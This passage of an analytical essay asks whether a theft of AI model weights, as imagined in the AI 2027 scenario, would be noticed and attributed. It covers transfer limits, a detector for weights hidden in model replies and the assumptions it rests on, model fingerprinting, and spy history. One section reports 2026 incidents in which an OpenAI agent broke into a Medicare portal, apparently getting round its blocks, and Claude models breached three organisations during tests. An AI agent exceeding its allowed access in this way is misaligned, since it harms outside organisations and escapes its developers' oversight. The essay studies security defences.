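Another reply is that China, as the obvious suspect, would be blamed anyway, so it has little reason to hide its role. This is a decent argument against bothering with deniability, but not against secrecy, because officials do not blame anyone for a theft they have not noticed. Even the case against deniability is weaker than it seems, since a President might hesitate to act on a suspicion that his advisers could not back up. But in AI 2027 he orders the sabotage without any public accusation. To prevent that,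 China would have had to mislead the intelligence agencies themselves, which is much harder than giving its diplomats a way to deny the theft.

Finally, the thief also has to keep the secret at home. In the story, China has merged its best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent, whose members would use Agent-2. Dean expects the number of people with access to secrets there to grow to around 1,000, with up to 1% of them, or about ten people, leaking to the Americans. Beijing could restrict the stolen model to a small team, but it would then give up much of the speed-up it stole the model for. Or it could tell the researchers that DeepCent had trained the model itself, but many of them would know that no such training run had taken place.

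## Whether the victim would notice the copying

Copying a model could expose the theft even if the thief wants to stay hidden, mainly because the files are so large. How much their size helps the victim depends on how fast data can leave the developer's data centres and whether anyone is watching the route the thief uses.

### File size and transfer rate

The relation behind the estimates is simple:

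time to copy = file size / transfer rate.

Dean's supplement pairs each forecast model size with a transfer rate. For April 2027 it gives 10 terabytes and 5 terabytes a month, so a thief would need two months to copy the model. Two months is also the cut-off in his security levels for weights, each of which requires a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking the model in less time.

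| Date | Size of the weights | Transfer rate | Time to copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB a month | 4 months |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB a month | 3.2 months |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB a month | 2 months |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB a month | 2 months |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB a month | 2 months |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come to more than two months, so they don't quite fit his definition, but the 2027 figures fit it exactly.

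Five terabytes a month is only about 2 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections can manage. A developer that wants the copying to take two months therefore has to limit the combined capacity of all the poorly monitored routes out of its data centres to roughly that of one home connection. OpenBrain had no comparable limit when Agent-2 was stolen. The thieves finished in under two hours, so if the model was at least 8 terabytes, Dean's figure for December 2026, they moved more than 4 terabytes an hour, over 500 times the rate in his April row.

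Without a tight limit on outgoing data, the victim's best chance of noticing the copying is that a monitor flags the burst of traffic as unusual, which may happen too late to stop the theft. A tight limit slows the copying, and each extra week gives monitors and staff another chance to notice it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 30% chance in any given month of noticing copying that is under way. The thief then finishes unnoticed with probability

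0.7^(size / rate).

A thief copying a 10-terabyte model at 5 terabytes a month would have a 49% chance of finishing unnoticed. A limit of 1 terabyte a month would cut that chance to about 3%. Under the same limit, the chance would be about 17% for a 5-terabyte model.

Dean expects models to shrink later in 2027, as automated research finds ways to get more ability out of fewer parameters, and smaller models are quicker to copy. Between April and December 2027, a developer would have to halve its limit on how fast data can leak out to keep the copying time at two months. If it left the limit unchanged, the time would fall to one month.

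Tight limits on outbound traffic are also awkward for a company that sells access to its models, because it has to send out replies all day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies running models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. A thief moving 5 terabytes a month would add about 170 gigabytes a day, which might not stand out by volume alone. Some developers limit outbound traffic anyway to protect their weights, and Rinberg and colleagues give Anthropic as an example. Dean thinks the main challenge in reaching SL3 for weights is restricting fast connections out of data centres.

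The size of the files does little to make theft noticeable if legitimate copying is routine. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at the leading American companies could interact with model weights in their daily work at the end of 2024. With that many people, staff would need good records to tell an improper copy from a proper one. Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute (in a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, 2026) recommends logging every access to the weights in records that nobody can alter, with immediate alerts for events such as large transfers at odd hours.

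The rest of that publication gives reasons to doubt that companies were doing this well. It summarises a roundtable of about 50 people from government, industry and academia, held in July 2025. Participants thought that many AI laboratories still had the security of a start-up or a university department and could be compromised without noticing, because companies take a long time to discover breaches and can see little of what happens inside their own systems. They also objected to relying on outsiders to report an intrusion. These are opinions, and companies may have improved since, but the group included people from the industry.

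### A detector for hidden data in replies

A limit on the volume of outgoing data does not separate replies that contain only an answer to the customer from replies that also carry hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues, from Harvard, the Stevens Institute of Technology, Anthropic and the MATS research training programme, studied what a developer could do about this. In their scenario, an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and tries to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to users.

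They distinguish three speeds of theft:

- Fast: the thief finishes before people can intervene.
- Intermediate: the copying takes days or weeks, so a response team may be able to notice it and step in.
- Slow: the copying takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the end.

The theft in *AI 2027* is fast. Rinberg and colleagues argue that any working detector forces a thief either to copy quickly and get caught or to copy slowly enough to escape detection. They aim to make undetected theft so slow that it is hardly worth attempting.

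Their detector depends on the fact that a model's replies are far more predictable than they look. A model writes one token at a time, and chance plays a part in each choice, but the chance comes from a starting number called a seed. Running the same model on the same prompt with the same seed should give nearly the same reply. The developer can use this as follows:

1. It logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed.
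2. A separate verification server picks logged replies at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. The server checks, token by token, how likely it is that the honest model would have produced that token with that seed.
4. Security staff look into any large discrepancies.

The match is never perfect, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, rounding could have changed about 2% of tokens. An attacker can hide data without setting off the detector only within this variation, so measuring it gives an upper limit on how much can leak.

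Checking a reply takes less computation than writing it, since the server can examine the whole reply in one pass. The server also does not need to check every reply. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. One message may not be enough for a detector to recognise the hidden data, however, and a detector that needed 100 such messages to be sure would have to sample 12,460 for the same 99% chance.

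The team tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, in replies of up to 500 tokens. The team calculated the most information an attacker could send using only tokens the detector would let through, rather than staging thefts.

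In the main result, for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information the same traffic could otherwise carry, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of honest tokens. The abstract instead gives the false-alarm rate as less than 10⁻², or 1%. For every million honest tokens re-checked, that would allow up to 10,000 false alarms rather than 100.

A leak of 0.5% means that the thief needs at least 200 times as long. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of traffic a day, where the copying time goes from about a day to more than 200 days. The same relation as before applies, with the leaked share of the traffic as the transfer rate:

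time to copy = size / (daily traffic × leaked share).

Copying Dean's 10-terabyte model with the same traffic would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the service were ten times as busy, it would take 200 days again. So the protection weakens as a company gains customers or its models shrink. Still, 200 days is most of the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027*, so a thief in that scenario would end up with a badly outdated model.

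The guarantee holds only under several assumptions about what the attacker cannot do:

- The verification server runs its code honestly, so the attacker who controls the first server has not taken over this one too, and it offers no way out for the weights.
- The logs are complete and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which replies the server will re-check.
- The random numbers behind the replies come from a source the attacker cannot control.
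- Every message that leaves answers one that came in, and the attacker has no other way to send information out.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest ways to make these assumptions more believable, such as having independent teams run several verification servers. A verification server needs to report little more than whether a reply passed, so the developer can restrict its connections much more than those of a server that serves customers. A developer could probably satisfy the assumptions against a criminal group, but it would be much harder to be sure of this against a state's top-priority operation that had years to prepare and perhaps an insider on the developer's staff.

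A bigger limitation for judging the scenarios is that the study covers only one of many ways a model could be stolen. It deliberately excludes stolen hardware and copies that leave through a developer's own computer. The theft in *AI 2027* relies on an employee's legitimate access, so this detector would have missed it. The study describes the detector as insufficient on its own and recommends combining it with outbound limits, tighter controls on staff access and identity checks on heavy users.

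The figures may also not carry over to a frontier model. The largest model tested has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than a 10-terabyte file would hold. Commercial services may also be less repeatable. When the team sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the replies diverged at about 5% of the points they compared, versus 0.2% for a Llama model running on their own system. The limit on the leak would be looser for a less repeatable service. The model's developer has more control than an outside customer, so it could probably reduce some of this variation.

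An alarm also does not prove theft. Rinberg and colleagues describe the scores as signs that something deserves investigation, and leave the security team to decide how many odd tokens, from which users or machines, should trigger a warning. Ordinary software faults set off the detector as well. The researchers present this as an advantage, since it would give a company an everyday reason to run the system. But staff could get used to alarms that turn out to be faults, and be slow to suspect a thief.

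Random checks can deter people as well as catch them. Rinberg and colleagues compare them to a prison designed so that inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They add that this works only if the thief cannot take everything at once and stands to lose enough from getting caught. The thieves in *AI 2027* take everything at once, and they expect OpenBrain to find out.

### What the poll leaves open

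The poll behind Dean's forecast put the chance that the American government would find out about the theft in under a month at 46.9%.

Suppose first that the government eventually finds every theft and has the same chance each month of finding one that is still hidden. The chance that a theft stays hidden for one month is 53.1%, so the chance that it stays hidden for six months is 0.531⁶, or about 2%.

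If the government can never find 30% of thefts, it has to find 67% of the rest in the first month to reach 46.9% overall. If it keeps finding the rest at the same monthly rate, the share of all thefts still hidden after six months is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.33⁶, or about 30%.

| Time since the theft | Share still hidden if the government finds every theft in the end | Share still hidden if it never finds 30% |
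| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 53% | 53% |
| 3 months | 15% | 33% |
| 6 months | 2% | 30% |
| 12 months | less than 0.1% | 30% |

The 30% is an illustration. The poll is consistent with any figure from zero to 53.1%, and the maximum applies if the government learns of a theft within a month or not at all. The participants' answer could therefore have come from someone who thinks a theft would certainly come to light by the summer, or from someone who thinks it has an even chance of staying secret for good.

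The choice of assumption affects how much a developer can conclude from hearing nothing about a theft. Suppose a security chief thinks there is a 30% chance that someone copied the weights six months ago, and has heard nothing since. If the victim always finds out eventually, at the steady rate above, that chance falls to about 1%. If the victim never discovers 30% of thefts, it falls only to about 11%.

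If detection happened at a steady rate, the government would find only 2% to 3% of thefts on the first day. But the rate is probably not steady for a fast theft, since the best chance to notice comes while terabytes are being transferred. If most of the 46.9% fell in the first few hours, the story would be a reasonable guess.

A fast theft that the monitors miss may stay hidden for a long time, because the traffic has stopped, the victim still has the files, and the logs are getting older. This suggests a pattern closer to the right-hand column than to the middle one, with discovery coming either quickly or after a long wait, although nobody asked the participants about it. Defectors, spies and the thief's own later behaviour could still reveal a theft even if nobody noticed the copying.

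The question also leaves unclear whether the month begins when the theft starts or when it ends. This hardly matters for a theft that takes two hours. But if a theft takes two months under a tight limit, a government that learned of it within a month of the start could still interrupt it, while one that learned of it a month after the end would have missed it for three months. The participants may have had different cases in mind.

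### How long AI companies took to learn of their own agents' intrusions

In 2026 two leading AI companies discovered weeks or months afterwards that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither case involved theft, but they show how long unusual activity could go unnoticed at companies that make frontier models.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The fullest account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It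 got into the portal at around 4 or 5 in the morning of June 19, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

By August 12, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs and recorded the incident. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, 84 days after the breach, which the agency had not found by itself. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email was sent. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Albanese said that investigators would look into why government systems had failed to detect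 the breach.

Anthropic was running its models through hacking exercises in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but by mistake they did. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three models broke into the systems of three real organisations over six test runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic found the breaches on July 24, while reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed its own models' attack on Hugging Face. The earliest breach had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on the day in April.

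The organisations that Claude broke into were little better at noticing. Hamit reports that two of them had not detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, say more broadly that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed. Anthropic admitted that it could have done more to review its network logs and test transcripts. When Claude put a malicious package on a public software registry, the registry's security systems did remove it after only about an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). By then 15 computers had run it, and Claude had used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

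Both delays are longer than the month in the poll, but two cases are too few to show which column of the table is right. Even if the government found every theft at the steady rate, about a third would stay hidden for 54 days, and between 9% and 17% would stay hidden for as long as the earliest Anthropic breach did.

These intrusions are an imperfect comparison for the theft of weights. The companies were the source of the intrusions, not the victims. The agents took very little, such as parts of program files or a few hundred rows of a database, so the defender had no large transfers to detect. A developer also presumably watches its weights more closely than a test environment. The last two differences suggest that it would notice a theft of weights sooner.

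On the other hand, the companies had complete records of what the intruders did, because the intruders were their own models. Anthropic took only three days to find its breaches after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A foreign service would not leave such records and would try to hide, whereas Anthropic said that its models were not trying to escape their tests and treated real systems as part of the exercise. The Medicare agent may have been less innocent, since Albanese said it had found a way around the portal's blocks, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tried to hide its actions from OpenAI.

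The known delays also exclude intrusions that nobody has found. A company searching its own test runs would not find a thief who never took part in one.

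## How a theft missed at the time could come to light later

If nobody notices the copying, the victim may still learn of the theft later from the thief's messages, an outside investigator, the stolen model or an informant on the thief's side. In *AI 2027*, AI far surpasses people within ten months of the theft, so discovering it a year later would be too late to affect the race.

### Atomic spies and the Venona decrypts

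The Soviet theft of American atomic bomb designs is probably the closest precedent for a state stealing a rival's most valuable technology, and the Americans took years to discover much of it. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, the British physicist Klaus Fuchs offered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1941 and later passed on detailed weapons designs from Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the bomb. Nobody caught him during the war.

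Fuchs's theft came to light because the US Army had kept copies of encrypted Soviet telegrams since 1939. In February 1943 it began to study them in a secret programme later called Venona, described in the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019). Soviet intelligence turned words into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that sender and receiver share. Nobody can break this cipher if each page is used only once, but the Soviet centre that made the pads apparently reused some pages.

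That mistake let the analysts read parts of the messages, though slowly. On December 20, 1946, Meredith Gardner read part of a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. The messages referred to spies by code name, so investigators still had to work out who they were. They identified Fuchs in the summer of 1949, more than seven years after he started spying, and he confessed in January 1950.

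Venona also depended on luck. The analysts could read 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15% of those from 1943 and only 1.8% of those from 1942. If three messages in a year mentioned a particular spy, and the analysts had the same chance of reading each message, their chance of reading at least one would have been 87% for 1944, 39% for 1943 and 5% for 1942. A single message might also say too little to identify anyone.

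Soviet intelligence found out about Venona early but couldn't do much about it, because the Americans already had the telegrams. Bill Weisband, a KGB agent, worked inside the army unit from 1945, and the British official Kim Philby, also a KGB agent, regularly received summaries of the translations. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts* dates Soviet knowledge of the programme to 1949, while NSA mentions an informant's claim that the KGB had learned something about it in 1944. A thief who learns years later that the victim has kept incriminating records can't do much about them either.

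Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. The FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing and the government did not want to reveal Venona in open court. The public heard about him only after the government released the decrypts in 1995.

Investigators never identified some of the others. In 1943 a source code-named QUANTUM gave the Soviets secrets about gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and nobody has established who it was. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and even Soviet intelligence never learned his name.

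These spies stayed hidden while the authorities were catching others. In February 1943 security officers learned that the Soviets were trying to contact physicists at Berkeley. The officers put the scientists under surveillance and, when possible, had them drafted to keep them away from sensitive work. A developer that regularly catches intruders could likewise be missing the most capable ones.

### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

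Computer intrusions by states can also last for years. In the SolarWinds case, Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with Orion, network management software that many American agencies used. GAO (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, dates the start of the breach to as early as January 2019. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* summarises a New York State regulator's finding that the intruders first accessed Orion around September 2019. They inserted malicious code in February 2020, and between March and June SolarWinds unknowingly sent corrupted updates to 18,000 customers.

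Another victim discovered the SolarWinds breach. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* explains that the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. It told SolarWinds about the compromise on December 12, between 15 and 23 months after the first access. Microsoft then told several federal agencies that intruders had been in their systems. If the Russian intruders had left FireEye alone, they might have stayed hidden for longer.

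Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that Microsoft and several governments named in May 2023, stayed hidden for longer. In February 2024 American agencies said it had kept access to the networks of some critical infrastructure operators for at least five years.

| Case | First access | Discovery | Public naming | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klaus Fuchs | Late 1941 | Summer 1949 | 1950 | Decrypted Soviet telegrams, then a confession |
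| Theodore Hall | November 1944 | Early 1950s | Mid-1990s | Decrypted Soviet telegrams |
| SolarWinds | January to September 2019 | November to December 2020 | April 2021 | A security company investigated its own breach |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier, for some victims | By May 2023 | May 2023 | Microsoft and government agencies investigated |

### What the statistics on dwell time leave out

Security firms measure delays like these as dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and the victim's discovery of it. Google-owned Mandiant found a median dwell time of 14 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool that gives intruders lasting access, averaged 393 days.

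Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 investigations. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%, often to demand a ransom. Spies stay quiet, so if we exclude the cases the attackers revealed, outsiders account for about 40% of the rest (34 / 86). The share for espionage alone could be higher or lower.

Mandiant's median of 122 days to discover an espionage intrusion covers only cases that somebody found and asked it to investigate. If half of all espionage intrusions never come to light, victims discover only a quarter of the total within 122 days.

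The theft in *AI 2027* happens about 300 days before the end of the story. If victims discover intrusions at a steady rate, a median dwell time of 122 days means that within 300 days they find 82% of the intrusions they will ever find. With an average of 393 days, they find 53%. If half of all intrusions never come to light, these shares fall to 41% and 27% of all intrusions. These are rough estimates. Dwell time starts at the first access, so when data leaves midway through an intrusion, the time from theft to discovery is shorter than the dwell time. But a thief who copies the weights in an afternoon and never comes back gives the victim fewer chances to notice.

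An intruder may still have hidden access after a breach has been found and cleaned up. After the clean-up of the SolarWinds breach, GAO warned that the Russians might still have undiscovered access to the networks of agencies and companies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

A late discovery may also be incomplete. Mandiant says many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so those with long intrusions cannot tell how the intruder got in. It also says some intruders delete logs. A developer that discovered a year-old intrusion might never learn whether the intruder had copied the weights.

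### Whether a developer would recognise its own model

A theft can come to light if the thief lets other people use the model. Banerjee claims that if a state published a stolen model or served it online, the developer "could easily figure out" that the model was its own, and gives the secret passphrase as an example. He makes the claim in a footnote and does not test it, but several recent studies are relevant to it.

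The passphrase may not survive if the thief trains the model further. In *KinGuard* (2026), a modest amount of further training erased one kind of planted fingerprint entirely and made another, a version of one called IF, unreliable. In *DNF* (2026), further training cut the recognition rate of a similar fingerprint to 0%, but IF stayed at 100%, so the two papers partly disagree. Both papers propose replacements, which gives their writers a reason to look for weaknesses in older methods.

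Newer planted fingerprints seem to last longer. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that its own method recognised the marked models in all 57 tests, including after further training, and did not wrongly flag any of three unmarked models. Three is too few to say much about false alarms, since a test that wrongly flagged 60% of unmarked models would still clear all three about 6% of the time.

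A developer that planted nothing can use traces of ordinary training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the fact that a model remembers what it saw late in training slightly better than what it saw early. Their test works as follows:

1. The developer trains its model on examples in a random order and keeps a record of the order.
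2. It measures how probable the suspect model finds each of a large sample of those examples.
3. It checks whether the suspect finds the later examples more probable than the earlier ones.

An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because the order was random. The developer can therefore calculate a p-value, the probability that an innocent model would produce so strong a pattern by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 retrained versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower for all but six. A developer that tested 1,000 innocent models at that threshold would have about a 0.001% chance of accusing any of them. The retraining had also made three of the models that best escaped the test much worse at predicting ordinary text.

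The test also still worked after much more training. One 7-billion-parameter model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the data that the test relied on, and the p-value was still below one in 10,000. But the test needed 256 million tokens of queries, about 50 times as many as the team used for ordinary retrained models from the same project. A thief selling access to a stolen model might notice that many queries from one customer.

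Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use a simpler method that needs no record of the training. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parents, count how often the suspect and each possible parent pick the same next token, and compare this with the rate for unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the method found 80% to 90% of the derived models. When the researchers specified the suspected parent in advance, as a developer looking for its own model would, almost every match was correct.

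Matching outputs can mislead, however. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against someone deliberately hiding a model's origin, as an intelligence service would, and they expect heavy modification to cause misses.

Recognizing a stolen model is even harder in a commercial product, because customers often reach the model through other software. *CertClaim* (2026) compares tests of whether a coding service really runs the model it advertises. With GPT-6.1 Sol, five earlier tests wrongly flagged between 0% and 67% of honest services. Detecting theft is a different problem, but a developer testing a rival's coding tool would face some of the same difficulty.

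A match is also harder to interpret because, in *The Shape of Ownership*, a model trained on the marked model's answers could inherit its fingerprint. A thief could then more easily pass off a stolen copy as the product of distillation. This excuse would be weak for a model that the developer had never released, since outsiders could not have collected its answers.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that compares models' weights directly and can distinguish modified copies of a model from models distilled from its answers. The developer needs the suspect model's weights to run the test, so it works if the thief has published the model but not if the model is only available through an online service. The test also does not show which of two related models came first. Dated training records would settle that for the original developer, though perhaps not for a sceptical foreign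 government.

Outsiders have already accused a company by comparing model weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleges that Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, appears to derive from Qwen-2.5 14B, a rival Chinese model. The correlation between the two averaged 0.927, far above the usual level for unrelated models. This is one paper's accusation, and anybody could download Qwen-2.5 14B. Still, the case shows that publishing a suspicious model can lead outsiders to investigate its origin.

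I think Banerjee is probably right that a developer could easily identify a stolen model if the thief publishes it or serves it online with few changes. "Easily" is too strong if the thief retrains the model heavily or hides it inside a product, and none of these studies tested a model close to the size of Agent-2. The claim also doesn't apply to a private sale, because neither the buyer nor the seller would let the developer test the weights. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, though he doubts that they are worth it.

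### A thief who keeps the model inside

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent uses Agent-2 for its own research, so OpenBrain cannot send the stolen copy a passphrase or test prompts. OpenBrain might see some text the model wrote, such as published code. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two methods of identifying models from text alone. One needed several hundred thousand tokens. The other needed as few as 320 in small experiments, but the developer had to retrain copies of its own model. This second method also stopped working well once the thief had trained the stolen model on an extra 1% of the original amount of data. DeepCent could defeat either method by publishing nothing that Agent-2 wrote.

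DeepCent might make the mistake of training a public model on Agent-2's answers. If the fingerprint carried over, OpenBrain could find it by testing the public model. A careful intelligence service would probably forbid such training, even though it would improve the product.

DeepCent's progress might also reveal the theft. The Soviet bomb tested in August 1949 was almost identical in design to the one the Americans had first tested four years earlier, and OSTI estimates that spying probably saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months. To suspect theft from the date alone, an American would have needed to know to within about a year how long the Soviets would have taken without spies.

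DeepCent's gain would be even harder to see at first. If Agent-2 doubled DeepCent's pace of algorithmic progress, then after three months the company would be about three months ahead of where American analysts expected it. Estimates of a secret project's progress could easily be wrong by that much. If DeepCent demonstrated Agent-2 itself, the change would be more obvious, but the Americans might still attribute it to a breakthrough or distillation. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, the intelligence agencies notice a far bigger jump and still do not know that China has stolen Agent-4.

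Suppose analysts start with a 20% chance that China has the model, and expect to see such a jump 80% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it does not. Seeing one would raise the chance of theft to 67%. If breakthroughs and distillation produce similar jumps 30% of the time without theft, the chance would rise only to 40%, which is enough to justify a search but hardly an attack.

Demand for computing power seems a weaker clue to a theft by DeepCent. A 10-terabyte model fits on about 50 chips if each has 200 gigabytes of memory, and nobody outside would notice one extra copy. Speeding up research would take far more chips, but DeepCent already has them in a huge data centre and could run Agent-2 in place of its own models. A state with few chips would have to buy or rent more, which is more likely to attract attention.

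That leaves people. Dean's forecast has up to 1% of the Chinese project's insiders leaking to the Americans. At that rate, if n people know about the theft, the chance that at least one of them is an American source is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This gives about 10% for a team of 10, 40% for 50 and 87% for 200. A hand-picked team would probably leak less than average, but people outside the team may also know. Igor Gouzenko, who defected in Ottawa in 1945 and exposed Soviet spying, was a code clerk. At DeepCent, the people in a similar position might be the technicians who run the data centre or the staff who write reports for Beijing.

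The Americans would also have to believe what they heard. Whittaker Chambers took part in Soviet espionage in the 1930s and tried to tell the authorities, but according to the NSA they did not heed him until the FBI questioned him carefully in 1945.

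## Whether the theft could be pinned on a state, and whether a government would say so

A developer that learns of a theft, whether from an alarm the same day or a defector years later, still has to work out who was behind it. In *AI 2027* this takes no visible effort. Real investigators usually need more time, and they are less certain about which government sent an intruder than about how the intruder got in.

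### From traces to a culprit

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe how investigators do this, drawing on interviews with analysts in government and at security companies. They reject the common idea that an attack is either traceable or untraceable. Investigators reduce their uncertainty gradually, by working on three kinds of question:

- Technical: how did the intruder get in, and what did it do there?
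- Operational: what preparation and skills did the operation need, and what sort of group has them?
- Strategic: who ordered it, and why?

Evidence on the victim's machines can often settle the technical questions, but the strategic ones require assumptions about what a foreign government wants, so confidence in those answers tends to be lower. OpenBrain's staff might be almost certain which servers the weights left from but only fairly sure who ended up with them. Attribution can also begin with the strategic questions, because an intelligence agency sometimes hears of an operation before the victim's technicians find any trace of it.

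Many technical clues come from intruders' habits. Intruders reuse code and servers to save effort, which lets investigators link one operation to another. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also wrote a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared parts that few people had access to. Investigators can't make this kind of link from tools that many groups use. Working hours can also be a clue. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the officers' software checked for instructions during the Shanghai working day and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends.

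The theft in *AI 2027* takes less than two hours, too short to reveal a daily work schedule with a regular lunch break. The thieves would leave much less of a pattern than those officers did, although investigators could also look for traces of the months of preparation.

Sometimes a single careless person gives an organisation away. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's nickname, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping. He then found a folder named "office" in Chen's online photo album. The buildings and military hats in the pictures led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. This is convincing evidence, but it depended on a mistake that an intelligence service's best people would be less likely to make on its most important operation.

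Governments can use sources that companies lack. In 1998 American investigators discovered MOONLIGHT MAZE, a set of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI's investigators. In early 1999 the Defense Department joined the investigation, and a military task force added intercepted communications and human sources. It also used old overhead images of suspect buildings to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. With that help the investigators blamed the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty. In *AI 2027*, then, OpenBrain might be the best at noticing the theft, but the White House would have to rely on its intelligence agencies to identify the thief.

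Rid and Buchanan expect attribution to be worse when investigators have less skill and money, less time, or a more sophisticated adversary. The Americans in *AI 2027* would have all the skill and money they wanted, but they would face a capable adversary and have very little time. Rid and Buchanan are optimistic overall because intruders "reliably make mistakes". They can only have based that view on operations that somebody discovered, and they acknowledge that most of the convincing public evidence came from an operator's mistake.

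### A state, but which one?

Russia is also trying to steal the model, so the signs of a state operation on that February morning would not rule it out. Russia's attempt fails because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places, but officials in Washington have no obvious way of knowing that when the alarm goes off.

A small calculation shows how little such signs add to the case against China. Suppose that before looking at the evidence, analysts put the chance that China did it at 70%, Russia at 15%, other states at 5%, and criminals or other non-state thieves at 10%. Suppose also that the skill on display is nine times as likely if the thief was a state, whichever one it was. (All of these figures are invented.) To update, the analysts multiply each starting probability by how well that suspect explains the evidence, then divide by the total:

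China = (0.70 × 9) / (0.70 × 9 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.10 × 1) = 6.3 / 8.2, or about 77%.

The evidence lowers the probability that the thieves were non-state actors from 10% to about 1%. The probability that China was responsible rises only seven points, because the evidence implicates Russia just as strongly. China remains 4.7 times as likely as Russia, as it was before the analysts looked. Even proof that a state was responsible would only raise China's probability to 70/90, or 78%.

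Raising the probability that China was responsible above 77% would take evidence that fits China better than the other suspects. A clue six times as likely to result from a theft by China as from a theft by anyone else would raise it to about 95%.

The result depends mostly on the starting figure, and some readers will think 70% too low because no other rival in the story has the chips to make much use of Agent-2. If the analysts started at 90% for China, 5% for Russia, 2% for other states and 3% for everyone else, the same signs would raise China to about 92%. That may well be enough for a President, but nearly all of that confidence would come from what the analysts believed about China before the theft. An analyst who starts with a high figure because China has a motive, and then cites the motive as evidence, has counted it twice. Rid and Buchanan warn about this with an invented example,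 in which Saudi investigators find that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without supporting evidence, that Iran directed them.

### Planted clues

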